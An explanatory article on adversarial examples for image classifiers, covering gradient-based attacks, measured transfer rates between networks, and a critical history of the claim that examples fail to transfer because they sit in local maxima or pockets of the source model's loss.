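# Loss-surface geometry and local maxima as explanations of why adversarial examples fail to transfer between neural networks

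## What are adversarial examples, transfer and the loss surface?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The input is usually a photograph, and the change to its pixel values is often too faint for a person to notice. Many adversarial examples work on more than one network. An attacker can compute one on an available network, the source model, and then try it on a different network, the target model. The example transfers if the target model also misclassifies it.

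Adversarial examples often fail to transfer between models, and one explanation is geometric. It treats the loss as a landscape and the attack as a climb. On this view, the example sits on a small bump in the source model's loss, or in a small pocket of wrong predictions, and the target model has no bump or pocket in the same place.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The standard measure of its error on one image is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

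Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two into one formula, in which the attack is the inner problem:

maximise L(x′, y) over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the perturbation limit, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The images within the limit form a "ball" around x, which is actually a cube under L-infinity. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran their attacks under both norms in *BlackboxBench*, but L-infinity is more common. A typical L-infinity limit is 16/255, which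 means each colour value can change by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

To climb, an attack needs the input gradient: one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as a straight slope around x. On a straight slope the best move under an L-infinity limit is to shift every pixel by the full ε in its uphill direction, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters:

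x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The one-step gradient sign attack shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Small shifts can fool a classifier because their effects add up. If a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, the attack moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

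For logistic regression the single step is exactly the best attack in the cube. A deep network's gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated it in small steps of size α:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

Each update computes the gradient afresh at the current image, moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss, and clips any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. With ε = 16 and α = 1 on the 0–255 scale, their rule gives 20 updates, enough to reach the edge of the ball. Researchers call this procedure the basic iterative method, I-FGSM, IGSM or projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD often starts from a random point inside the ball.

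### Gradient, Hessian and decision boundary on two pixels

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.6), and its correct label is A. A classifier computes the score z = 2x₁ − x₂ and gives A the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The score is 0.4, the probability of A is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, is the line z = 0. The input gradient is (−0.80, 0.40), so lowering the first pixel value or raising the second increases the loss.

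With ε = 0.2, the one-step attack moves to (0.3, 0.8), where the probability of A is 0.45 and the prediction changes to B. The iterated attack with α = 0.1 moves first to (0.4, 0.7), where the loss is 0.64 and the prediction is still A, and then to (0.3, 0.8), where the loss is 0.80. A third update would lead to (0.2, 0.9), which is outside the ball, so clipping returns it to (0.3, 0.8).

The Hessian is a table of how fast the gradient changes from point to point, with one entry for each pair of pixels. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along particular directions. At x, the eigenvalue is 1.20 in the direction straight towards the decision boundary, so the slope steepens that way, and 0 in the direction parallel to the boundary, where the slope stays constant. A large top eigenvalue means that the surface curves sharply, and a smooth model is one whose top eigenvalue stays small.

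Now add a target model with the score z = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its score is 0.1 on the clean image and still 0.1 on the adversarial one, so it answers A both times and the example does not transfer. The two models' uphill directions differ. Gradient similarity measures this as the cosine of the angle between their input gradients at the same input:

similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

where the norms are L2. The value is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Here it is 0.32. Neither toy surface has an isolated bump or a pocket anywhere, so a failure to transfer doesn't require one. Whether bumps and pockets cause the failures in real networks is an empirical matter.

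### Counting transfer

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, so it transfers if the target model misclassifies the example. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, so it transfers only if the target model gives that label, which is much harder to achieve.

The basic count is simple. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) takes the P examples that fool the source, counts the Q among them that also fool the target, and reports Q/P. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds a condition:

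transfer rate = probability that the target is wrong on x′, given that both models are right on x and the source is wrong on x′

The condition matters because a target that mislabels the clean photograph will probably mislabel the altered one too, and that error would be wrongly counted as a success for the attack. If the source mislabels the clean photograph, the attack has no correct prediction to change. Without the condition, the transfer rate also depends on the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the source, so rates from different experiments are not comparable.

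Papers differ in which images they use to measure transfer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every model they tested classified correctly. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) requires only that the target model classified the original image correctly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) set no such condition in the largest recent benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, and report the share of all attacked images that the target misclassifies.

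That benchmark is still the best guide to typical transfer rates. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a perturbation limit of 16/255, and the source model for the figures below is ResNet-50. VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while Swin and ViT are vision transformers. The targeted attack in the last column raises the chosen label's raw score over 300 steps.

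| Model attacked | One step, untargeted | Ten steps, untargeted | 300 steps, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source itself) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 57.2% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 22.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 16.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 10.5% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 2.4% |

The iterated attack succeeds almost every time on its source model but less often than the single step on every other model. Bumps in the loss surface peculiar to the source might explain this result, but the pattern isn't universal. Wu and colleagues used five larger steps and a perturbation limit of 15 on the 0–255 scale, and found that the iterated attack transferred better for most pairs of networks. From ResNet-101 to DenseNet-121, it succeeded 46.9% of the time, against 33.2% for the single step. The single step did better only from VGG networks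 to the other two families. Higher transfer rates are also possible, since attacks designed for transfer exceed 90% on ViT in the 2026 benchmark.

Its missing condition affects some of the figures. One of the targets had gone through adversarial training, which means it was trained on adversarial examples to make it resist them. The one-step attack scores 40.0% on this model and the iterated attack 39.7%, while nearly all the targeted attacks score 0.2% or less. The model probably mislabels about 40% of the unaltered images. The one-step attack also fools its own source only about half the time, so the figures in its column are not percentages of the examples that fooled the source.

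Transfer also depends on which model is the source and which is the target. Wu and colleagues found that adversarial examples generated iteratively transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 at a rate of 58.7%, but from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 at 15.9%. The similarity between the two models' gradients at the clean image is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the gap by itself.

### Two loss surfaces

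The loss depends on the image and on the weights. With the weights fixed, the loss is a surface over inputs, with one dimension per pixel value, or 150,528 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Attacks change the image to climb this surface. Training changes the weights to descend a surface over weights, which is the loss averaged over the training images.

Papers on transfer discuss loss surfaces over both inputs and weights, and they use "flat" and "sharp" for both. A flat maximum over inputs is an adversarial image that one can alter a little without lowering the loss much. A flat minimum over weights is a trained network whose weights one can alter a little without reducing its accuracy much. Some attacks in the survey by Wang and colleagues search for flat regions over inputs, while others retrain the source model so that its weights lie in a flat region. Evidence for one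 kind of flatness is not necessarily evidence for the other. Below, "loss surface" means the surface over inputs unless the text specifies weights.

Mądry and colleagues explored the loss surface over inputs on two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (thumbnail photographs). For each of several images, they ran the iterated attack from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. The loss was lower halfway between two end points, but still well above the loss at a random point.

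A single image has many adversarial examples, and the one an attack returns depends on where the attack starts. If these examples have nearly equal loss on the source network, their loss is little help in predicting which ones will transfer. The prediction would have to use some other property, such as the shape of the loss surface around each example.

### Maxima on the edge of the ball

In school calculus, a local maximum is a point where the gradient is zero and the surface curves downwards on all sides. An attack confined to a ball often stops at a point where the gradient is not zero. In the two-pixel example, it stopped at the corner (0.3, 0.8), where the gradient is (−1.10, 0.55), larger than at the start. The loss keeps rising beyond that corner, but the images there are outside the ball. Every allowed image nearby has a lower loss, so the corner is a local maximum of the constrained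 problem, though not of the surface itself.

The size of the gradient is therefore the wrong test of whether an attack has finished. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a better one for the L-infinity ball:

c(x′) = ε‖∇L(x′)‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇L(x′)

The first term uses the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The whole expression, c, is the most the loss could still rise within the ball, judging by the slope at x′. It is zero if the gradient vanishes inside the ball, or if every pixel has reached its limit in its uphill direction. It is also zero if some pixels are at their limit in that direction and the gradient is zero for the rest. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) works out the conditions for this mixed case. In the toy example, c is zero at the corner. For a deep network, c must be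 zero at a constrained maximum, but it is also zero at a saddle point inside the ball.

Many published attacks stop before they reach a local maximum of the loss. The benchmark's iterated attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255 under a limit of 16/255, so a pixel can reach its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign through all ten steps. Other versions stop as soon as the label changes. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that this took a median of three steps on an undefended ResNet-50, with a limit of 4/255 and steps of 1/255. Such an example has just crossed a decision boundary and may be far from a maximum.

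Long runs don't always converge either. Doldo and colleagues found that when the attack failed to fool the network, it often cycled between the same few points on the edge of the ball, perhaps because the loss had a maximum outside it. They saw no cycles in the interior. Because these attacks failed, they are evidence about the geometry of the ball more than about the examples whose transfer is in dispute. Still, in papers on transfer, "local maximum" usually means a constrained maximum, or simply the point where the optimiser stopped.

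### Why a failure to transfer matters

An attacker with full access to a network can compute adversarial examples on it directly, which researchers call a white-box attack. Many attackers lack this access, though some can query the target and learn from its answers. In a pure transfer attack, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, the attacker works offline and doesn't interact with the target until the final attempt, so the attack takes few resources and is hard to notice. Its success depends on the transfer rate, so a rate of 90% poses a much greater threat than one of 7.5%.

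People who test defences also use transferred examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, recommends them because a defended model's loss surface is often too badly behaved for a gradient attack to climb, and computing the examples on another model avoids that surface. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reported a mild case, in which their adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of one-step examples computed on itself and 19.6% of those computed on the original, undefended network.

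Testing a network only with transferred examples can badly overstate its robustness. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 64% accuracy against transferred examples but only 46% against the strongest direct attack they tried, a difference of 18 percentage points. A transferred example may fail because the target is robust or because the example works only on its source network, and the transfer rate is the same in both cases.

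## Where does the local-maximum explanation come from?

The explanation took about ten years to reach its present form. It started in 2013 as a remark about why adversarial examples exist at all. Later authors traced it to a plot of the inputs around a single photograph.

### Pockets and rational numbers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for that label. The search succeeded on every image they tried. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Computed changes of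 about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) concluded that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. To explain how such pockets could lie close to nearly every image, the paper compared them to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any point. Szegedy et al. offered this only as a possible explanation and added that they didn't have a deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

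Szegedy and colleagues were surprised that the examples transferred at all, and were not trying to explain failure to transfer. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples from a network trained on one half fooled an identically built network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they increased the size of each change from about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping its direction the same, the rate rose to 43%. On a differently sized network trained on the same half as the source, it rose from 26.2% to 98%. They inferred that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting to one model, which is nearly the opposite of what later authors used pockets to argue.

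All the stretched examples still fooled the source network, which also fits poorly with the idea of small pockets. Moving further in the same direction should soon lead out of a small pocket and back to correct predictions.

Others objected that the analogy lacked a mechanism. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) shows that a classifier with this defect is easy to define. Its example gives one label to the positive irrational and negative rational numbers and another label to the rest, so every irrational number has numbers with the wrong label arbitrarily close to it. Szegedy and colleagues had not explained why training a network would produce such a strange rule, beyond suggesting that deep networks are highly non-linear.

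A year later, Goodfellow, Szegedy and a colleague rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, although Goodfellow and Szegedy had both worked on the 2013 paper. They moved one image of a handwritten 4 by varying amounts, ε, along the gradient-sign direction and recorded a network's score for each digit. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples along this line therefore occurred in contiguous regions, "not in fine pockets".

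Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that different classifiers make the same mistakes, which wouldn't happen if each had its own scattered pockets. A deep network and a simple linear classifier agreed on the wrong label for 84.6% of the adversarial digits that both mislabelled. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so a change that works against one usually works against the others.

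This is decent evidence against the rational-number picture, at least for small networks on MNIST. It is weaker evidence against pockets in general, because a plot along one line doesn't show what lies to either side. The linear account also mainly explains why adversarial examples transfer, not why they fail to. On this account, a change should transfer if it is large enough and points at least partly in a direction that increases the target model's loss, so failures would come from changes that are too small or point the wrong way. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the linear account did not explain every mistake that classifiers share.

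### Liu and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer between large networks. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks that classified all of them correctly: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They measured distortion as the root mean square change in pixel values, on the 0–255 scale. Their main attack adjusted the image with Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks. They put no limit on the distortion but controlled it through the learning rate, which sets the step size.

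They reported each network's accuracy on the altered images. Every network had labelled the originals correctly, so 100% minus that accuracy is the share of altered images it mislabelled.

| Change to the image | Distortion | Fooled the source | Fooled another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, small steps | 1.2–1.6 | 100% | 0–16% |
| Adam, large steps | 22.5–23.8 | 100% | 61–95% |
| One step along the gradient | about 23.5 | 95–99% | 75–93% |
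| Random noise | 23.6 | – | 14–33% |
| Adam, aiming for a chosen label | 22.9–23.6 | 100% | 0–4% gave that label |

The hole would later help to explain the contrast between the first two rows. Examples with tiny distortions fooled the source model every time but almost never fooled any other model. Examples with larger distortions transferred well, and size alone doesn't account for this, because noise of the same size caused far fewer errors.

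The second row is also a problem for the simplest version of the local-maximum explanation, which is that reaching a maximum of the source model's loss is enough to stop an example from transferring. Liu and colleagues ran that attack until the loss levelled off, so its examples had presumably come close to a maximum, or at least a plateau, yet most of them transferred.

Optimising for longer reduced transfer only slightly here. Averaged over the 20 pairs of networks, the Adam examples fooled the other network about 80% of the time and the single-step examples about 82%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones, and the benchmark figures in the previous section show a wider gap. Those attacks share a limit on the largest change to any pixel. A single sign step uses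 the full limit but an iterated attack often does not, so the total distortion differs. Liu and colleagues matched the total distortion, which may be why the gap nearly disappeared, though their attack and networks were also different.

Examples meant to produce a chosen label rarely transferred. Even when the distortion was raised to about 31, the other networks gave the chosen label at most 5% of the time. Attacking four networks at once worked better. At a distortion of about 30, the fifth network then gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network was held out. Untargeted examples computed this way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with a distortion of only about 17.

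The effect extended to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data Liu and colleagues did not know. Of the targeted examples made with VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the photograph and 2% received labels close to the target label. For examples made with four networks together, the figures were 76% and 18%. The service used its own set of labels, so the researchers had to judge by eye which ones were close to the target.

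Liu and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients. The average cosine between two networks' input gradients at the same photograph was between 0.01 and 0.04, even among the three ResNets, so the uphill directions were almost at right angles. They concluded that Goodfellow and colleagues' account, which relies on different models having similar weights, does not hold for ImageNet networks. That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, so an average of 0.02 is small but well above chance. Still, it is odd that the examples transfer so well between networks with such different gradients, and Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in the decision boundaries.

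### A hole in one slice

Nobody can draw a decision boundary in 150,528 dimensions, so they drew a flat slice through it. They started from a photograph x of an anemone fish and picked two directions. The first, δ₁, was VGG-16's gradient at that photograph. The second, δ₂, was a random direction at right angles to the first. Both had length 1. Each point (u, v) on the slice then stands for one image:

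x + uδ₁ + vδ₂

The original photograph is at (0, 0). Moving right follows VGG-16's gradient, and moving up or down adds a fixed pattern of random noise. Liu and colleagues ran all five networks on the images across this slice and made a map for each, colouring each point by the label it received. Because the slice is the same, the five maps can be laid over one another.

In every map the correct label filled a region around the centre, and the outlines of the five regions matched closely. The regions were narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. Along the gradient, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets. Liu and colleagues took the matching outlines as a partial explanation of why untargeted examples transfer. The maps also help to explain why targeted examples from a single gradient step almost never work, even on the source network. Across the whole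 slice, each network gave only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so no point on the slice would produce any of the others.

Inside the region of correct predictions, VGG-16's map had a "small hole" where the model gave a wrong label. The other four maps had no such hole, so an adversarial image inside it would fool only VGG-16. Liu and colleagues wrote that this "may partially explain" why adversarial examples with small distortions exist but do not transfer well.

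The only direct evidence for the pocket is one hole in one network, on one slice through one photograph. Because the slice follows VGG-16's gradient, it was more likely to show a hole in VGG-16 than in the other networks. A slice along ResNet-50's gradient might have shown a hole in ResNet-50, or no hole in any network. A hole in a slice also need not be a closed pocket. The wrong predictions in VGG-16's hole could connect to a large region of wrong predictions through a direction that the slice leaves out, just as a hole in the cut face of a block of wood may be part of a tunnel that leads outside.

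Liu and colleagues did not report how many of their 100 small-distortion examples for each network lay in holes, so it is unclear how many the holes might explain. An example that has only just crossed the source network's outer boundary would also fail to transfer to a target network whose boundary is slightly further out, even without a hole.

For a second plot in their appendix, they moved another photograph along VGG-16's gradient and recorded whether ResNet-152 still labelled it correctly. The label became wrong after a small change, then correct again, then wrong, then correct, and finally wrong. They count four intervals of wrong labels, although their description lists only three. Either way, the wrong labels along this line were not contiguous, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had found that they were on MNIST.

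The gaps in this plot are a property of the target model. An example computed on VGG-16 could fail on ResNet-152 because it lands in a gap where ResNet-152 classifies it correctly, whatever the shape of VGG-16's loss. The local-maximum explanation, which developed from these gaps, places the irregularity in the source model instead. Liu and colleagues had evidence for both explanations.

The gaps end once the distortion is large enough. Liu and colleagues tested transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 by increasing the distortion in small steps, and for every photograph they found a distortion that fooled both networks. The largest one needed was about 81, which would be obvious to anyone looking at the picture.

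### How the hole became a maximum

In their main text, Liu and colleagues describe a hole in a decision region, not local maxima. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made the connection to local maxima in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They proposed adding momentum to the iterated attack, so that it follows a running sum of past gradients instead of the current one. They argued that the ordinary iterated attack moves greedily, drops into "poor local maxima" and "overfits" the source model. The idea that momentum carries an optimiser past such maxima came from older work on training neural networks, where getting stuck is a common concern.

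Later in the paper, Dong and colleagues connected this to the earlier plot. They reasoned that because decision boundaries are similar between models but not identical, a model may have exceptional regions around an image, and they cited Liu and colleagues' hole as an illustration. They then wrote, "These regions correspond to poor local maxima in the optimization process", but gave no derivation or measurement to support this step. Their evidence was that successive updates point in more similar directions with momentum than without it, and that the ordinary attack fools other networks less often as the number of steps grows from one to ten. Both results are consistent with the explanation, but neither locates a maximum or a hole. Dong and colleagues also offered another explanation, that steadier updates produce a larger total distortion, which may help transfer by itself.

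The phrase spread quickly. The momentum attack won both attack tracks of a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, and the competition's report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), repeats the argument almost word for word. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) explains the poor transfer of iterated attacks the same way, again without separating local maxima from overfitting. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) illustrated the idea with a diagram of a single input feature, in which the attack stops at a local maximum of a complex source model's loss and the same point fails on another model. They labelled the diagram conceptual, and it plots no data.

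In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) shifted the explanation from the height of the local maximum to its sharpness. They wrote the attack as a minimisation, so their "sharp local minimum" is a sharp local maximum of the loss as defined here. In their one-dimensional sketch, an ordinary attack ends at the tip of a narrow spike. A slight change to the source model's weights moves the spike sideways, leaving the example where the attack no longer works. The same shift would matter little on a broad maximum. This mechanism is clearer than the one Dong and colleagues had given, but it concerns a source model with slightly altered weights. A separately trained network with a different architecture is a much bigger change, and the sketch doesn't show that its loss surface would resemble a shifted copy of the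 source's.

In the first version of *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) treated the hole as a general finding. They wrote that Liu and colleagues had "empirically demonstrated" that examples that transfer poorly "often fall into local maxima" on the source model, and they described tiny pockets inside the correct region that exist only for that model. Their description of the pockets is fair, but "demonstrated" and "often" overstate the evidence, which was a single hole that Liu and colleagues had offered as a possible partial explanation. The reference to local maxima is closer to Dong and colleagues' reading of the plot than to Liu and colleagues' own discussion of it.

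*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) still repeats the claim that sharp maxima can lead to overfitting to the source model and so reduce transfer. It also defines a flat maximum as one where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the loss, which mixes the loss surface over weights with the loss surface over inputs.

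### Four claims under one name

Saying that an adversarial example failed to transfer because it was "stuck in a local maximum" may mean that it lay in a pocket of wrong predictions, reached a poor maximum, reached a sharp maximum, or overfitted the source model. Each of these can be true without the others, and testing them requires different measurements.

A pocket is defined by predicted labels, so testing for one means checking the predictions all around the example. For a classifier with only two labels, Dong and colleagues' inference from holes to local maxima is valid. The prediction changes where the correct label's probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is higher than that everywhere inside a closed pocket, so it must have a local maximum there.

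With more labels the step can fail, because a pocket of wrong predictions can exist without a maximum of the loss inside it. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and the other two labels 0.35 and 0.25. Its prediction is right, and the loss is 0.92. At a neighbouring point it gives the correct label 0.42 and the others 0.45 and 0.13. The prediction is now wrong, but the loss has fallen to 0.87. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so the step can fail there too. A local maximum can also exist without a pocket. The two-pixel attack in the previous section ended at a constrained local maximum, and the wrong predictions there filled half the plane.

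A local maximum is poor if its loss is low compared with the other maxima the attack could have reached. One can test for this by restarting the attack from many points. When Mądry and colleagues did so, the restarts ended at nearly equal losses, which suggests that their networks had few poor maxima. A poor maximum would also explain a weak attack on the source network, but iterated attacks fool the source almost every time. To explain why they fail on the target, one must also assume that points with a higher loss on the source tend to have a higher loss on the target.

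Sharpness describes how narrow a maximum is. A maximum can be high and narrow, as in Qin and colleagues' sketch, or low and broad, so a test for poor maxima does not show whether a maximum is sharp. Sharpness is usually measured by how far the loss falls when the example moves a little, or by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian at that point. The link between sharpness and transfer depends on the target's loss surface being roughly the source's with small shifts.

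An adversarial example has overfitted if its loss is high on the source model and low on the target. This implies no particular shape for either loss surface, and by itself it only restates that the example failed to transfer. Overfitting becomes a more informative explanation when it is used to predict that further optimisation on the source will reduce success on other models, as Dong and colleagues observed. Even that prediction does not require any maximum. In the two-pixel example, the attack raised the source's loss and left the target's unchanged, although neither surface had a local maximum.

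## How could a local maximum stop an example from transferring?

The most common form of the explanation is that the attack reached a local maximum of the loss that only the source model has. This is a deductive argument with three premises, and testing each one would take a different kind of experiment.

1. The source model's loss is the sum of a broad shape, which other models share, and narrower irregularities of its own. Comparing the losses of separately trained networks on the same inputs would test this.
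2. The attack stops on one of these irregularities, which supplies most of the loss it reaches. Testing this means examining the source's loss surface around finished adversarial examples.
3. The target model has no such irregularity there, and the shared part of the loss is too low at that input to cause an error. Running the target on inputs all around the example would test this.

If all of this is true, the source model gets the example wrong and the target model does not, so the example fails to transfer. This follows whether or not the irregularities are narrow. Narrowness matters for the further claim that sharp examples are the ones that fail to transfer, and that an attacker can do better by looking for flat regions. Testing that claim requires comparing the sharpness of examples that transfer with the sharpness of examples that don't.

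Wu and colleagues argued that accurate networks agree on most photographs, so their losses should have similar large-scale shapes. They attributed failures to transfer to local fluctuations in the source network's gradient. He, Lou and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Adversarial Example Decomposition* by separating the part of a perturbation that networks share from the part specific to one network. They trained copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed one perturbation against a single copy and another against nine other copies together. They then removed from the first perturbation the component that lay along the second. The remainder fooled its own network 60.2% of the time but five fresh copies only 20.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% and 46.7% for the whole perturbation.

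So a large part of a perturbation works mainly on the network it was made for. In their example, this private component was about 3.4 times as long as the shared one. This doesn't establish that the private component is a bump, because the two-pixel classifiers described earlier would give a similar result without any bumps.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack can change an input in only one way, by an amount u between 0 and 8, and the unaltered input is at u = 0. The source's loss is S and the target's is T:

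S(u) = 3 exp(−(u − 6)²/8) + 2 exp(−(u − 1)²/0.08)

T(u) = 3 exp(−(u − 6)²/8)

A model makes an error when its loss exceeds 1.5. Each exp term is a bell-shaped bump. Both models' losses have a broad hill of height 3 at u = 6, and the source model's loss also has a spike of height 2 at u = 1, a tenth as wide as the hill. The layout resembles the diagram by Demontis and colleagues, which also has a loss threshold for errors, but here the reader can calculate the values.

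At u = 0 the source's loss is 0.03 and rises gently to the right. An attack that climbs in small steps stops at the top of the spike, near u = 1, where the source's loss is about 2.13 and the target's is about 0.13, so only the source misclassifies the input. To reach the hill from there, the attack would first have to descend to a loss of 0.29, near u = 1.6, which an attack that only climbs can't do. The source's predictions are wrong between u = 0.83 and u = 1.18, then right again until u = 3.65.

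A single step of length 8 would jump over the spike and land at u = 8, where both losses are 1.82. That example transfers, although its loss on the source is lower than at the spike. Local maxima can therefore explain experiments in which one large step transfers better than many small ones.

An attack can also get past the spike by climbing an averaged surface, which replaces S(u) with its average over inputs near u, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. At u = 1 the spike contributes 0.39 and the hill 0.22, so the averaged loss there is about 0.61. The averaged surface rises steadily from 0 to 6, so an ascent on it ends at about u = 6, where S and T are both 3 and both models err.

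The noise has to be wide enough to smooth away the spike. With a standard deviation of 0.2, equal to the spike's width, a bump of height 1.55 remains and still stops the climb. The bump disappears only when the standard deviation reaches about 0.8. A theorem in *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) shows more generally that the wider the Gaussian noise, the more slowly the averaged gradient can change from point to point.

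Wu and colleagues tried the same averaging on ImageNet networks, with noise of standard deviation 15 on the 0–255 scale. Averaging brought the source's gradient closer in direction to the target's, and averaging over more noise samples brought it closer still. For one photograph, they split ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. A small move in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small move in the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large move along the remainder did not.

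That is roughly what the explanation predicts, though the map covers a single photograph and the gradients come from the clean image rather than from a maximum where an attack stopped. Too much noise is also harmful in real networks. The best standard deviation was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161, and beyond that the average includes gradients from inputs too far away to be relevant. Extra noise does little harm in the one-dimensional example because the hill is symmetrical and much larger than the spike.

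### Sharp peaks that transfer and flat peaks that fail

The adversarial example fails to transfer here because only the source model has the narrow spike, while both models share the wide hill. If the target also had the spike, and its hill had a height of 2 instead of 3 so that the two models still differed, the attack would stop on the spike as before. But the target's loss there would now be 2.09, so the adversarial example would transfer even though the spike is very sharp.

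If the source has only the hill and the target has only the spike, the attack climbs smoothly to u = 6 and stops on a broad, flat maximum. The target's loss there is almost zero, so the example fails to transfer. Averaging the source's loss would not help, because the source has no spike to remove. Flatness on the source is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

A flat region of the loss surface doesn't help an example transfer unless the loss there is also high. The surface is less steep around the unaltered input, u = 0, than around the top of the hill, but neither model makes an error at u = 0. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* makes this point about real attacks, some of which reach flatter regions but lower losses.

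Flatness could still matter in two ways. First, the target's surface might be a slightly displaced copy of the source's, as in the sketch by Qin and colleagues. The example on the spike at u = 1 would then transfer only if the displacement were less than about 0.17, while an example on top of the hill would transfer at displacements of up to about 2.35 because the hill is wider.

Flatness might instead be only a sign that an example is on a shared peak. If shared peaks tend to be wide and private peaks narrow, flat examples will transfer more often because they tend to be on shared peaks, not because they are flat. Moving an example to a flatter region without reaching a shared peak would then not improve transfer. A correlation between flatness and transfer would fit both explanations, so it couldn't show which is right.

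### Three measures of flatness

Papers on transfer measure flatness in three main ways, and in each a larger number means a sharper point. Here x′ is the adversarial example, L is the source model's loss, and r is the radius of a neighbourhood around x′.

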